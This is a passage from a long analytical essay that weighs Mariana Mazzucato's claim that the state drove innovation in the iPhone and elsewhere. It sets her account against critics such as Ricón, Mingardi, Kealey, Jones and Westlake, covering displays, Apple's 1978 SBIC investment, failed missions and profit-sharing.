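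The iPhone's screen can follow several fingers at once, which lets a user pinch a picture to shrink it. Mazzucato credits Wayne Westerman and John Elias of the University of Delaware, whose company, FingerWorks, Apple bought in 2005. Elias studied electronic circuits that imitate nerve cells, and in 1996 the two wanted to train them to recognise the paths that fingers trace across skin. No tablet on the market could record several touches at once, so they built one. Their department paid for the first prototype, and NSF and a fellowship programme linked to the CIA supported the research. Westerman and Elias called the result serendipitous, so it is another case in which public funders got something valuable they had not asked for.

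Ricón argues that the grants were not crucial because others had developed multi-touch earlier. Nimish Mehta built a multi-touch device at the University of Toronto in 1982, though it was not a screen. According to the computer scientist Bill Buxton, whose history of the subject Mazzucato cites, Bob Boie made the first multi-touch screen at Bell Labs. The artist Myron Krueger had also used hand gestures to control computers. These examples show that Delaware did not invent multi-touch, but only some of them were private. Toronto is a public university, so Mehta's device increases the state's share of the credit while reducing that of NSF and the CIA. The technology Apple bought did come from Delaware, with federal support.

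### Displays

The display has the longest history of any part, and no single country or type of funder dominated its development. A liquid crystal display uses electricity to change how a thin layer of liquid crystal affects light. The modern version needed a reliable way to do this, stable, fast-responding chemicals, and a sheet of glass with a tiny transistor behind each pixel.

Private companies led the early work on liquid crystal displays. George Heilmeier and Richard Williams at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) proposed the displays in 1963. Around 1970, James Fergason at Kent State University in Ohio developed the twisted nematic cell, the arrangement that all later liquid crystal displays build on. Martin Schadt and Wolfgang Helfrich developed it at almost the same time at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche.

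The British government funded two of the next steps. Its defence electronics laboratory wanted to replace the bulky glass tubes in radar sets, so it funded George Gray at the University of Hull, who developed suitable liquid crystals. Chemical companies, especially Merck, then did much of the work of finding good mixtures and making them extremely pure. The laboratory also supported Walter Spear and Peter LeComber at the University of Dundee, who found a way to make transistors from a thin film of silicon that could cover a large sheet of glass. In 1979 researchers demonstrated displays that used these transistors, and IBM, Toshiba, Sharp and Hitachi hurried to develop them for mass production.

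Mazzucato credits the transistors to Peter Brody's group at Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, which in the 1970s had about 25 people and got most of its money from the US Army. That is correct, but Bernard Lechner's team at RCA had already built a small display on the same principle in 1968. The Army wanted displays that glow, which soldiers could read at night, rather than liquid crystals. According to one of Mazzucato's sources, a 1992 paper by the political scientists Jeffrey Hart and Michael Borrus, the government's money was "too little in the wrong place" to develop the technology. Brody's transistors used cadmium selenide, which proved hard to mass-produce, and the industry moved to the Dundee type.

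Mazzucato describes how Brody asked one corporation after another for money, was refused, and in 1988 won a $7.8 million DARPA contract for a firm called Magnascreen. She leaves out Panelvision, which Brody founded between those refusals and the contract. It raised about $13 million between 1979 and 1984, much of it from venture capitalists, and became the first company to sell displays of this type. Its investors gave up when Japanese competitors arrived, and sold it in 1985. Private investors were thus willing to take the early risk but not to pay for a large factory.

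Washington did no better at keeping the industry. It put small tariffs on Japanese displays and gave an American research consortium $1.25 million, but production stayed in Japan and later spread to South Korea, Taiwan and China. Ricón thinks this hardly matters, since customers everywhere got better and cheaper screens, but it is evidence against the idea that American agencies guided the technology to market. Ricón tests only the funders Mazzucato names, so he leaves out Hull and Dundee, where researchers did some of the most useful publicly funded work.

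### Batteries and signal processing

Lithium-ion batteries store a lot of energy for their weight. Exxon paid for early research on rechargeable lithium batteries in the 1970s. The key material, lithium cobalt oxide, came from John Goodenough's laboratory at the University of Oxford, and Sony sold the first commercial batteries in 1991. Mazzucato stresses Goodenough's funding from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation in the late 1980s, after he moved to the University of Texas. The department's grants may have improved later batteries, but they can't account for Sony's, which made portable electronics practical, because the material it used already existed by then.

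The entry for signal compression concerns the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for splitting a sound into its frequencies. James Cooley of IBM and John Tukey of Princeton published it in 1965 with support from the Army Research Office. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found essentially the same method in the early nineteenth century. Ricón argues that two mathematicians with good jobs hardly needed the Army's money, and that if credit belongs to whoever funded the work, IBM and Princeton deserve at least as much as the Army.

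The MP3 format itself, which made music files small enough to carry around, would have been a stronger example for Mazzucato. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which combine public funding with contracts from industry, did much of the work on it.

### Parts where the state's role was slight

The weakest entry in the figure is the microprocessor, a complete computing unit on one chip, which Mazzucato credits to DARPA. Intel released the first commercial one in 1971, having developed it for Busicom, a Japanese maker of calculators, and Texas Instruments produced a rival the same year. DARPA's main contribution came later, when it paid universities to work out how to design chips with many thousands of transistors. Mazzucato also points to Sematech, a consortium of chip makers that received about $100 million a year from the government, but it began only in the second half of the 1980s. These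 programmes improved an existing technology. The evidence is stronger for her broader point about early government orders for chips.

For memory chips, the White House chart gave IBM and DARPA equal credit, and Ricón found IBM, Intel and Hitachi in the technical history but no government programme. For cellular networks, Mazzucato relies on a 2010 report by the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank. The report states in one sentence, without details, that the American military supported earlier advances in radio telephones. Bell Labs worked out the idea of a cellular network in the 1960s and 1970s, and commercial services opened in Japan in 1979 and Chicago in 1983. European governments did have a part in GSM, the digital standard that the first iPhone used, but, as with the display, the figure credits a different public contribution.

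### The $500,000 investment in Apple

Mazzucato also argues that the state helped finance Apple itself. In 1978 the company received $500,000 from Continental Illinois Venture Corporation, a fund owned by a Chicago bank. The fund was licensed as a Small Business Investment Company (SBIC) under a programme that Congress created in 1958. In *Slate*, Mazzucato described the money as a "grant" and as government cash support. In the *Harvard Business Review* she wrote that venture capitalists entered only after government funding had brought Apple to a "critical proof of concept".

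Neither description is accurate. The fund bought shares, and private investors had come in before it:

| Date | Investor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Mike Markkula, a retired Intel manager | $250,000 for a third of the company |
| January 1978 | Private investors, including venture capitalists | $517,500 |
| Summer 1978 | Continental Illinois Venture Corporation | $500,000 |
| Later in 1978 | At least one other investor | $100,000 |

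The figure for Markkula comes from the Computer History Museum's *Early Apple Business Documents*. The others come from Michael Moritz's history of Apple, by way of Ricón and an anonymous blog post, *Is Apple "dependent on the public purse"?* (2014). The post puts the fund's share of the money Apple raised in 1978 at 40% at most, although the amounts it lists imply about 45%. That is a large share, but Apple was not desperate for money. Its 1980 prospectus, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2018) released from its files, shows revenue of $7.9 million and a profit of $793,497 for the year to September 1978. Apple had also made a small profit the year before.

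It is also uncertain how much of the $500,000 was public money. The Small Business Administration, which issues the licences, describes these funds in its fact sheet on the SBIC programme as privately owned and managed. They invest their own capital plus money they borrow with a government guarantee, so the government repays the lenders if a fund cannot. The agency's *SBIC Directory* adds that the funds make "independent investment decisions", so no official chose to invest in Apple.

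Not every licensed fund borrowed. A licence once let banks own shares in businesses unrelated to banking. When the law changed to let them do so directly, about 100 bank-owned funds that had never used the guarantees gave up their licences, according to Mondaq's *Forming a Small Business Investment Company*. Lazonick and Mazzucato say that the Continental Illinois fund did have guaranteed loans, but these accounts don't show how much of Apple's $500,000 came from them.

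The government still claims some of the credit. Maria Contreras-Sweet, then head of the Small Business Administration, wrote in *This Holiday, SBA Celebrates the Brands We Helped Build* (2014) that the fund "helped seed Apple in its infancy" and sold its stake two years later for $44 million, 88 times what it had paid. A government that guarantees a loan gets no share of such a gain. The episode therefore supports Mazzucato's complaint about rewards better than her claim that the state took the early risk.

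Mazzucato also lists other help for Apple, including research tax credits, purchases by public schools and diplomatic pressure to open the Japanese market in the 1980s. Ricón objects that she doesn't estimate how much any of it was worth. Many American companies had access to the same tax credits and trade policy, so this help cannot explain much about Apple in particular.

### Apple's spending on research

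Mazzucato points out that Apple spent little on research relative to its sales, as one would expect if it did not develop its main technologies. Its research budget grew quickly after 1999, but its sales grew faster, so the ratio fell. A 2013 *Forbes* article about her book put the ratio at 2% to 3% over five years, compared with 9% at Nokia and 8% at Samsung. She infers that Apple's skill lay in combining technologies that others had developed, often with public money. Lazonick, Mazzucato and Tulum (2013), in *Apple's changing business model*, argue that taxpayers and workers therefore had a better claim to Apple's profits than the shareholders, to whom the company had just promised up to $100 billion.

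A low ratio shows that much of the research happened elsewhere, but not that governments paid for it. Jones, who thinks governments were necessary to the iPhone but did not build it, stresses that most of the private research behind it took place at Apple's suppliers. Their spending does not appear in Apple's accounts, so a comparison of public and private contributions would have to add up the research budgets of the whole supply chain. Mazzucato does not attempt this.

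Jones and Ricón also reply that combining technologies is difficult and valuable in itself. In 2007 other expensive phones had comparable screens and memory. Ricón attributes the iPhone's success to its design, its operating system and how carefully Apple made the parts work together. This explains well why Apple earned so much more than its competitors, since Nokia could draw on the same public research. It explains less about why any company was able to build such a phone, which is what Mazzucato meant her figure to show.

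Mazzucato's figures for the ratio of research spending to sales are now out of date. In its 2025 financial year, Apple spent about $35 billion on research, or roughly 8% of its sales, about the share *Forbes* had reported for Samsung. Apple now designs many of its own chips, so its research budget includes more of the work it once left to suppliers.

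## The case that markets, not the state, produce innovation

Mazzucato's market-minded critics seldom deny that public money went into technologies such as GPS, but they object to what she infers from it. Alberto Mingardi, a historian of political thought, runs the Istituto Bruno Leoni, a free-market think tank in Milan. In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, Mingardi (2015) argues that she must prove both that governments have intervened throughout the history of modern capitalism, which nobody disputes, and that industrial policy produced innovation in line with its declared goals. He thinks she never shows the second.

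Mingardi and the economist Deirdre McCloskey later expanded the criticism into a book, *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They attribute modern prosperity to a change in political and social ideas in north-western Europe between 1517 and 1789, which freed human ingenuity. Researchers based in Sweden edited two volumes of theory and case studies, Wennberg and Sandström's *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State* (2022) and Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula's *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024). Terence Kealey takes the most radical position, that governments need not fund science at all.

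### Plans and by-products

Mazzucato claims that the state both funded technology and chose its direction. Mingardi replies that she would need evidence that officials intended the results she credits to them. He thinks they usually had other aims, and that the civilian benefits were spillovers.

The internet is his best example. The public money behind its technical foundations was essentially defence spending. DARPA started ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1969 so that researchers could use one another's computers. NSF, which ran the main American backbone from the mid-1980s, kept most commercial traffic off it until the early 1990s. This restriction suggests that the government was not planning a commercial internet.

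Mingardi also cites the economic historian Price Fishback, who thought military funding helped the commercial internet because the military did not control projects tightly, encouraged researchers to share their results and funded small firms. On this view, DARPA succeeded partly because it gave little direction. Mingardi adds that the money went through American universities, which compete for grants, teachers and students, and that it might have achieved less in a more hierarchical system.

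Some of his history is unreliable. He credits packet switching, the method of sending data in small blocks, to two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, J. C. R. Licklider and Leonard Kleinrock. Historians usually credit Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies at a British government laboratory, both of whom had public funding. Licklider contributed mainly as an official, running DARPA's computing office from 1962 to 1964 and urging the researchers it funded to link their machines into one network. So at least one person in government did envision something like the internet, although as a network for research.

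In an article for the American Institute for Economic Research, McCloskey and Mingardi accept that GPS began as a military technology but say that phones could use it only after "entirely private" adaptations. This overstates the private role, since the armed forces paid for much of the work of shrinking the receivers. But the Pentagon wanted GPS for guiding weapons and locating troops, and had no plans for civilian phones.

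In a 2020 profile published by the IMF, Mazzucato asked her critics why, if the state is so bad at following hunches, it was spending billions on GPS "long before it came to support billion-dollar taxi companies". Arthur Diamond, an economist quoted in the same profile, says officials are not immersed enough in a problem to have good hunches. Her question is a fair reply to him, and so is the example of DARPA's programme managers, many of whom are leading scientists. But the GPS example doesn't rebut Mingardi, because if the taxi companies came long afterwards and nobody in government foresaw them, they are a by-product, as he says.

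Mingardi's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim about direction, but not the claim about funding. It may even strengthen the case for funding, since Nelson and Arrow justified public funding by pointing to unpredictable benefits to outsiders. The internet's history supports generous funding with loose control much more than it supports the idea that a government can name a social goal and expect innovation to achieve it.

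Some state-directed projects succeeded, including the Pentagon's satellite positioning system and NASA's Moon landing. But Dominique Foray, David Mowery and Richard Nelson, whom Wennberg and Sandström quote, warned in 2012 that such projects are the wrong model for problems like climate change. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each aimed at one technological capability and ended once they had it. Climate policy has no such end point, and it depends on millions of people and companies changing what they buy. None of the three opposes public research, so people can doubt missions without holding free-market views.

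Mingardi also found a weakness in Mazzucato's use of the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, one of four main examples in her chapter on the American state. The Act encourages companies to develop drugs for conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans by offering tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales, compared with five for other drugs. Direct research grants under the scheme came to only $14.1 million in 2014. Congress saw that companies would neglect drugs with few buyers and changed their incentives, which is a standard way to correct a market failure. The Act may well be good policy, but it is poor evidence for Mazzucato's theory, which is supposed to go beyond correcting market failures.

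### What a large state is bound to touch

During the twentieth century, government spending in almost every Western democracy grew from about 10% of national income to more than 40%. Mingardi thinks it would be surprising if none of that money had been connected to an innovation. He points out that Wayne Westerman, whose work led to the iPhone's touch screen, held one of about 2,000 fellowships that NSF awards each year. McCloskey and Mingardi joke that, by Mazzucato's logic, the city of Mountain View caused Google's search engine because it built the road outside the company's office.

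Public funding behind every technology in a phone may not be evidence that the state chose research well. Suppose a phone uses 12 technologies, each of which rests on ten separate pieces of research, and that governments paid for 40% of all research with no talent for picking the useful parts. The chance that a given technology has no public money in its history is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and the chance that all 12 have at least some is about 93%. Under these assumptions, we would almost certainly find that the state helped with every part of the phone, even though it had no skill in choosing.

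But the relevant figure is the state's share of research funding, not its share of national income, because most government spending goes on things like pensions, health care and schools. Even in 1964 federal research funding was less than 2% of American output, yet it paid for two thirds of the country's research and development. Anyone who studies technologies of that period will keep finding public money because the government was paying for most of the research, which is much of what Mazzucato says.

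The road is also an unfair comparison. It serves every business in Mountain View equally, so it cannot explain why one of them built a search engine. McCloskey and Mingardi leave out of their joke that Google's founders started theirs as Stanford graduate students, with help from an NSF grant for research on digital libraries. Public money counts as evidence when it covered a large part of the cost of the specific work. GPS clearly meets that standard, while a general fellowship like Westerman's is a borderline case.

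McCloskey and Mingardi's deeper objection is that Mazzucato treats every link in a supply chain as necessary, when people can often find an alternative. This is a claim about what would have happened without a given link, and the examples of the road and the fellowship can't settle it.

### Britain, America before 1940 and the railways

Mazzucato draws a general lesson about innovation mainly from the United States since the Second World War. Mingardi objects that this was also when government grew fastest, so she can't separate the effect of public investment from everything else that happened. He prefers to start with the Industrial Revolution. The British government at the time spent mostly on defence and interest on war debts, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr found hardly any policy aimed at long-run growth.

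Kealey extends the argument to America in his essay *The Case against Public Science* (2013), for the Cato Institute's online magazine *Cato Unbound*. The United States overtook Britain in income per person around 1890. Even in 1940, the country spent only $346 million on research and development, of which private sources supplied $265 million (77%). Edison, Bell and the Wright brothers all worked in this period. France and Germany spent much more public money on science in the nineteenth century, yet by Kealey's account their economies failed to catch up with Britain's.

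These cases refute any claim that innovation always needs heavy public spending on research. Mazzucato comes close to such a claim when she lists the railways among the innovations in which the state made the boldest early investments. Mingardi calls this astonishing, because private companies built the early railways and governments nationalised them later. He is right about Britain, but her description has some truth in the United States, where the federal government gave railway companies more than 100 million acres of land.

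The older cases are less informative about technologies that grew out of expensive science. A few skilled mechanics could improve a steam engine in a workshop, but nobody could have tested satellite navigation that way. Kealey's comparison also omits the German dye industry, which was far ahead of Britain's by 1900, helped by chemists from state universities. Even his figures for 1940 include $29 million of public money for agriculture. He dismisses this spending as contributing to overproduction, whereas Nelson considers agricultural research one of the clear successes of public funding.

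Kealey's other historical evidence is that growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year for almost two centuries, with no visible change when governments began to pay for science. If public research were as productive as its defenders believe, one might expect growth to have risen. But without public research, growth could have slowed as the easier discoveries ran out, and this possibility can't be excluded from the growth figures alone.

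### Missions that failed

The edited volumes are meant to cover the failed government interventions that Mazzucato leaves out, which research on innovation policy seldom examines. In their introduction, Henrekson and colleagues quote Josh Lerner, a Harvard economist who studies public support for new companies. Lerner wrote in 2009 that for each effective government intervention there had been "dozens, even hundreds, of failures".

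The best-documented case is Brazil's attempt to revive its shipyards. *The Cost of Missions* (Alves, 2024) studies it partly through interviews at a shipyard. In 2002 the state oil company, Petrobras, planned to buy two offshore rigs from foreign companies. Trade unions objected, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, as president, backed building them in Brazil. After the discovery of huge deepwater oil fields, the government turned this into a national programme. It offered cheap loans and tax exemptions, trained workers, and made oil companies buy much of their equipment from Brazilian suppliers.

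By 2012 the orders came to 131.4 billion reais, about $67 billion at that year's exchange rate. They covered 223 support vessels, 49 large tankers, 29 drill ships and 22 production platforms. Employment in the yards reached 82,000 in 2014, then fell to 29,539 by the end of 2018. Ten years after the programme began, building a ship in Brazil still cost more than importing one.

Alves gives several reasons. The contracts went mainly to construction companies that knew how to build dams and refineries but had little experience with ships. The yards were short of engineers and nearby suppliers, and Petrobras kept changing its designs after work started. Worldwide demand for cargo ships fell after the 2008 financial crisis, which shortened the long queues at foreign yards that had been a main reason to build at home. A vast corruption scandal centred on Petrobras did further damage.

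The $67 billion was the value of orders, many of them for vessels that Petrobras needed and would otherwise have bought abroad, so it was not all wasted. The public lost the extra cost of building them in Brazil, plus the subsidies, and Alves doesn't estimate either. The oil price also fell by more than half after mid-2014, which would have hurt the yards under any policy.

Brazil's programme is a good test of missions because, according to Alves, it had many of the features that Mazzucato recommends, including ambitious goals, public finance, private partners and detailed planning. But Brazil was trying to catch up in an old industry, so the programme does not test her claim about foundational technology well. The case also includes a public success, since Petrobras, which has long done its own research, increased the depth at which it could operate from 410 feet in 1977 to more than 8,000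 feet in 2010.

Henrekson and colleagues also cite the "War on Cancer", which President Richard Nixon announced in 1971 and compared to the Moon landing. Barack Obama launched a "Cancer Moonshot" with a similar aim in 2016, and Joe Biden relaunched it in 2022. Nixon's programme failed to conquer cancer, but it paid for a great deal of research that later treatments drew on. It therefore did better at producing by-products than at reaching its target, which is the pattern Mingardi describes and also a good argument for funding the research.

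A more recent example is Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that had nearly 6,000 employees by 2023 and went bankrupt in 2025. In *Explaining Northvolt's Bankruptcy and the Dilemma of Green Deals*, Sandström (2026) notes that governments justified their support as a way to make Europe self-sufficient, yet the company came to depend on Chinese equipment and expertise. But Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs were among its largest shareholders, so private investors made the same mistake.

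The editors set out to question missions and chose their cases accordingly, so their collection of failures has the same weakness as a collection of successes. Some of their judgments were also premature. *Directionality in Innovation Policy and the Ongoing Failure of Green Deals* (Sandström and Alm, 2022) included fossil-free steel among its cases before any full-scale plant had opened. Finding out how often missions work would require listing them all at the start and following each one to the end. Even a low success rate would not make missions a bad policy if the few successes were valuable enough, as in venture capital. Mazzucato says that governments should expect many failures, but unless she also says how many would be too many, no record of failure could count against her argument.

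Mazzucato replied directly to the first volume in a short Twitter post in April 2022, writing that the book attacked "a strawman of an idea" and that a longer article would follow. According to Henrekson and colleagues, who are not neutral, she didn't respond when somebody asked about the article four months later. Rainer Kattel, a colleague at her institute, called the collection "intellectually embarrassing". The straw man charge has some merit against critics who equate missions with orders from the top, because Mazzucato has written that newer missions should leave control decentralised and let companies and consumers influence the direction. But the charge doesn't answer the Brazilian case, in which companies took part throughout.

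### What else the money could have bought

Governments get their money from people who would have used it for something else. Mingardi complains that Mazzucato writes as if the state did not face scarcity. He adds that private investors who choose badly lose their own money, while everyone pays for a government's mistakes.

Suppose a government raises $100 million in taxes for research that produces benefits worth $150 million. Whether the country gains depends on what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the money. If their own uses would have been worth $170 million, the country is $20 million worse off, but if those uses would have been worth only $120 million, it is $30 million better off. Histories of successful technologies report the benefits of the research but leave out the value of the forgone uses, because nobody can observe it.

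Henrekson and colleagues put the European Union's Green Deal at €1 trillion over ten years, with €430 billion for hydrogen technologies. Money committed to hydrogen can't also pay for power lines or better batteries, or stay with taxpayers. In *Green Deals in the EU* (2026), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, the same three editors give eight reasons why they believe the programme is failing. But the €1 trillion figure overstates the public cost. By their own breakdown, only a little over half comes from the EU budget and its carbon market, and the rest includes private money that public guarantees are supposed to attract.

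Kealey believes that much of the lost private spending would have been on research. In his 2015 review of Mazzucato's book, he seized on her statement that drug companies are spending less on research while the state spends more. She calls this free riding, but Kealey calls it crowding out and says she avoids the term only by defining it narrowly, as the state using up savings that companies could have borrowed. He is right about the definition, since displacing private spending is crowding out whatever the mechanism. But the two trends occurring together does not show that one caused the other. Drug companies might also have cut back because new drugs had become harder to find.

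Mazzucato partly answers this objection by citing the Keynesian argument that public spending crowds out private investment only when the economy is already using all its resources. That was reasonable during the slump in which she wrote, but it applies less well to research programmes that last for decades, or to scientists, who are scarce even in a recession.

Kealey also attacks the theory of market failure. Arrow and Nelson assumed that rivals can copy a discovery cheaply. Kealey cites the economist Edwin Mansfield's study of 48 products, which found that copying a product cost on average 65% as much as inventing it and took 70% as long. Much technical knowledge is hard to write down. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied a new type of laser in 1971, he found that only scientists who had visited a laboratory with a working one managed to copy it. Kealey concludes that a company must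 do its own research to understand anyone else's, so it has good reason to pay for science without a subsidy.

This explains why companies do some basic research, but Kealey takes the argument too far. He adds 35% for the cost of staying expert enough to copy, bringing the total to exactly 100%, but does not measure that 35%. High copying costs protect an inventor from being undercut, but the copier pays its own engineers rather than the inventor. The inventor therefore still can't charge everyone who benefits, which was the problem Arrow identified.

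Kealey expects philanthropists to fund whatever science companies neglect. In *Why Philanthropy Comes Up Short* (2013), the political scientist David Guston replied that foundations pay out less when their investments fall. Many large ones stopped making grants in the recession after the 2008 crisis. Public money isn't always steadier. In 2025 the US government terminated or froze thousands of grants.

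Opportunity cost applies to every use of money, including tax cuts and private investment. The critics are right that Mazzucato needs to compare what public funding produced with what the money would otherwise have produced, but they haven't made that comparison either. Kealey writes that only an omniscient scribe could list the advances we have lost to public funding. If so, he can't know that they outnumber the advances Mazzucato would credit to it.

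### Customers, profits and losses

Mingardi's last main complaint is that Mazzucato leaves out consumers. An entrepreneur has to guess what people will want and find a way to supply it for less than they will pay. Profit shows that the guess was good, and a loss forces a change of plan. Officials get no such signal, so they can keep a project going long after customers would have ended it.

The economist Randall Holcombe, in a chapter of the 2024 volume, calls this the difference between engineering and entrepreneurship. Engineers solve a problem, while entrepreneurs have to create something worth more than it cost. The Moon landing was a triumph of engineering, but nobody can say whether it was worth what it cost, because it wasn't sold to customers.

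Concorde is the clearest example. The British and French governments wanted an airliner that flew faster than sound, and their engineers built one that worked. Only 14 entered regular service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines. Mazzucato answers that when the state fails, it has often been attempting something much harder than most businesses would. That difficulty may excuse a technical failure, but Concorde failed because passengers and airlines did not want it at a price that covered its cost.

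Mingardi also uses one of Mazzucato's own comparisons against her. In the 1970s the Soviet Union spent about 4% of its national output on research and Japan 2.5%, yet Japan grew much faster. She attributes this to Japan spreading its research over many industries, with a government ministry helping to coordinate it, while more than 70% of Soviet research went to the military and space. Mingardi replies that Japan had private companies that depended on selling to customers. Until 1991, Japan's government paid for less than a fifth of the country's research. Mazzucato mentions that the Soviet Union had no businesses to bring its technology to market, but he thinks she treats this as a detail. The comparison is strong evidence that research achieves little for the public without a market to turn inventions into innovations, though it can't show that a market would do as well without the research.

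The lack of market feedback matters most when officials aim at a consumer product, as with Concorde. It mattered less for GPS, because the armed forces commissioned it for their own use and could tell whether it worked. Basic research has no customers yet, so a private investor would have no sales figures to go by either. DARPA made up for some of the missing discipline by ending funding for groups that made no progress, though this tested whether a technology worked and not whether anyone would buy it.

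People who want public money also lobby officials. The economist Luigi Zingales raised this problem with Mazzucato in September 2026 on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*. He called talk of the common good "the oldest con in Washington", because every lobbyist claims to serve it, and said that companies keep capturing the government she wants to put in charge of redesigning markets. Mazzucato said on the programme that governments should make the common good an objective and write it into their contracts with companies from the start, so that they do not have to fix problems afterwards.

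She gave the IMF a similar answer when critics accused her of central planning. The state should set a direction and invest early, she said, but also stop companies from abusing patents and ensure that drug prices reflect the public's contribution. Such terms would help only if the officials negotiating them could resist pressure from the companies. Her own account of how the venture capital industry won tax cuts in the late 1970s suggests this would be hard.

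## The view that public research was necessary but not sufficient

Some writers accept most of Mazzucato's history but reject some of her conclusions. The physicist Richard Jones writes in *Did the government build the iPhone?* that governments did not build the phone, but it would not have happened without them. An energy analyst, a historian of British technology and two socialists also accept much of her history, but they object to different parts of her argument.

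### How governments help

Developing a technology involves two kinds of risk. Technical risk is the chance that nobody can make the product at the right price. Market risk is the chance that a competing product will have taken the customers by the time the new one is ready. Jones lists five forms of state support, which relieve companies of each risk to different degrees.

| Form of support | Example | Risk left with companies |
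|---|---|---|
| Grants for basic research | Universities and public institutes | All the risk of turning a discovery into a product |
| Building a whole system | GPS | Almost none |
| Contracts for research that serves a government goal | US aerospace, where the federal government paid for 63% of R&D in 2010 | Mainly market risk |
| Guaranteed purchases | Military orders for American electronics | Mainly technical risk |
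| Protection and cheap capital for young industries | Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | Some of both |

Guaranteed purchases work only if companies believe the promise. Jones thinks governments weakened their guaranteed prices for low-carbon energy by changing policy abruptly.

Hardly anyone disputes the grants for basic research. The usual view is that they create a common stock of knowledge, which companies compete to find uses for. Jones thinks this view underestimates the work that follows. A device for storing or displaying information is "not truly a technology until it can be manufactured", and working out how to manufacture it takes much more innovation, as the trouble with Westinghouse's display transistors showed.

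Companies deserve much of the credit on this view, since they did most of the manufacturing. But Jones adds that they have often refused to bear its costs and risks without state help. If so, Mazzucato is right that governments have to do more than fund basic research.

David Willetts, a former British science minister, supports her on this from experience. Mazzucato had written her pamphlet to oppose cuts by the Chancellor, George Osborne, but he agreed to invest in projects such as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Willetts recalls that presenting these projects as responses to market failures took "uncomfortable intellectual gymnastics".

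Jones also asks what governments want technology for. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States and its allies wanted to stay militarily ahead of the Soviet Union, and their strong electronics industries were a side effect. He would like governments to pursue affordable clean energy with the same determination. Solar power is better evidence than electronics that governments can reach such a goal directly, because early subsidies for making and installing panels made their price fall very rapidly.

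### What happens after the invention

Stian Westlake, who led policy research at the British innovation foundation Nesta, thinks Mazzucato has refuted the libertarian idea that government should get out of the way. In Nesta's *Some thoughts on The Entrepreneurial State*, he objects that she treats innovation as mostly inventing new technology. Apple also had to make the parts reliable and easy to use, negotiate with phone networks and record labels, and persuade people to buy the result. Investors heavily punished Nokia, Motorola and BlackBerry's maker, RIM, for fairly small mistakes in this work.

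Westlake cites work by the economist Jonathan Haskel which suggests that British businesses spend £8 on design, software, marketing and similar investments for every £1 they spend on R&D. That figure covers the whole economy, so it presumably includes a good deal of routine spending, such as advertising for old products. It still suggests that comparisons of research budgets leave out most of what companies invest in new products. Nokia's fate shows that companies take serious risks late in the process, but not that they would have taken the early ones.

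Sanders, Stam and Thurik (2024), in *The Entrepreneurial State Cannot Deliver Without an Entrepreneurial Society*, make a related argument about whole countries. They "do not challenge Mazzucato's facts" and agree that markets alone will not solve problems like climate change. But they argue that state missions bring benefits only where many people are free and able to exploit unplanned results. Eric Fossum, for instance, could start a company to sell the camera sensor he had designed for NASA, an option that Soviet engineers lacked.

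Mazzucato could reply that a state can help create such a society, as DARPA did by funding university departments and start-ups. The disagreement is then mainly about emphasis. A government that took the three economists' advice would focus less on choosing the right mission and more on education, competition and access to finance.

The sociologist Francesco Ramella thinks Mazzucato also exaggerates how far the state leads. In *Sfide cognitive, aspettative tecnologiche, coordinamento* (2014), a set of reviews by Andrea Bonaccorsi, Ramella and Richard Whitley, he objects that her state resembles a demiurge, a god who shapes the world. He prefers Fred Block's account, in which American agencies mostly brought people together and the strategy emerged from their dealings with one another. SBIR was a small programme, yet over thirty years it helped change the whole American system, which suggests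 that a government can sometimes do well with many small pushes instead of one large one.

### Claiming a share of the profits

Mazzucato wants the state to keep a financial interest in innovations it has paid for, through shares, royalties or loans that companies repay if they succeed. Westlake thinks this could work for a biotechnology company whose only drug came from an NIH grant. Rolls-Royce, however, relies on hundreds of pieces of research, many of them publicly funded, and some matter much more to its profits than others. Officials would have to decide what each one was worth. Bonaccorsi thinks this measurement problem can't be solved, and expects companies to invest less if they are unsure what they would owe.

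The difficulty is smaller when the state funds one company directly, because the two can agree on a stake at the start and nobody has to trace the profits back to a particular discovery. Rolls-Royce's case is hard because much of the research it uses was open to anyone.

Westlake also found problems with two of the three public investors that Mazzucato cites as models. The Finnish government gave its innovation agency, SITRA, shares in Nokia in 1991, having acquired them through a joint venture between Nokia and a state electronics company. Mazzucato wrongly writes that SITRA kept the shares from its own early investments in Nokia. Brazil's development bank reported a 21% return on equity in 2010, but the government was lending to the bank at a lower interest rate than the government itself paid to borrow, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the bank invested. Israel's well-regarded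 innovation office collects royalties only until a company has repaid its grant with interest.

Westlake would rather rely on tax. He points out that over 20% of British corporate profits go to the state, and that customers also gain from better products. Corporation tax brought in more than £40 billion a year when he wrote, while the science budget was about £5 billion. But supermarkets and banks pay corporation tax too, so the comparison does not measure the return on science.

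Michael Liebreich, the founder of the research company now called BloombergNEF, reaches the same conclusion, though he is more hostile to Mazzucato's argument. Liebreich (2018) accepts that the state must act on threats such as climate change and pandemics. He even agrees with her that "Risk has been socialised and profits privatised on an epic scale." But he blames tax avoidance, and thinks governments should clamp down on it instead of building a bureaucracy to manage thousands of investments a year. Universities already have offices that try to sell their inventions, and Liebreich says the scientists and companies that deal with these offices generally consider them incompetent.

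A crackdown on tax avoidance would raise money without anyone having to trace an invention's origins. But it would not satisfy Mazzucato, who argues in *The Common Good Economy* that the state can often do more by deciding before it invests who will benefit than by redistributing through taxes afterwards.

Liebreich would prefer governments to coordinate their policies on research, infrastructure, tax, trade and purchasing around public priorities, and have private companies compete to meet them. Companies would make more of the choices, but officials would still choose the priorities, so this approach avoids only some of the problems he sees in an entrepreneurial state.

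### Whether other countries can copy the United States

Most of Mazzucato's successful cases are American. In 1960 the United States accounted for 69% of the world's research and development, public and private. Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, argues that no country today is that dominant, so it is misleading to generalise from the American case. He compares it with post-war Britain, which in his view also had an entrepreneurial state.

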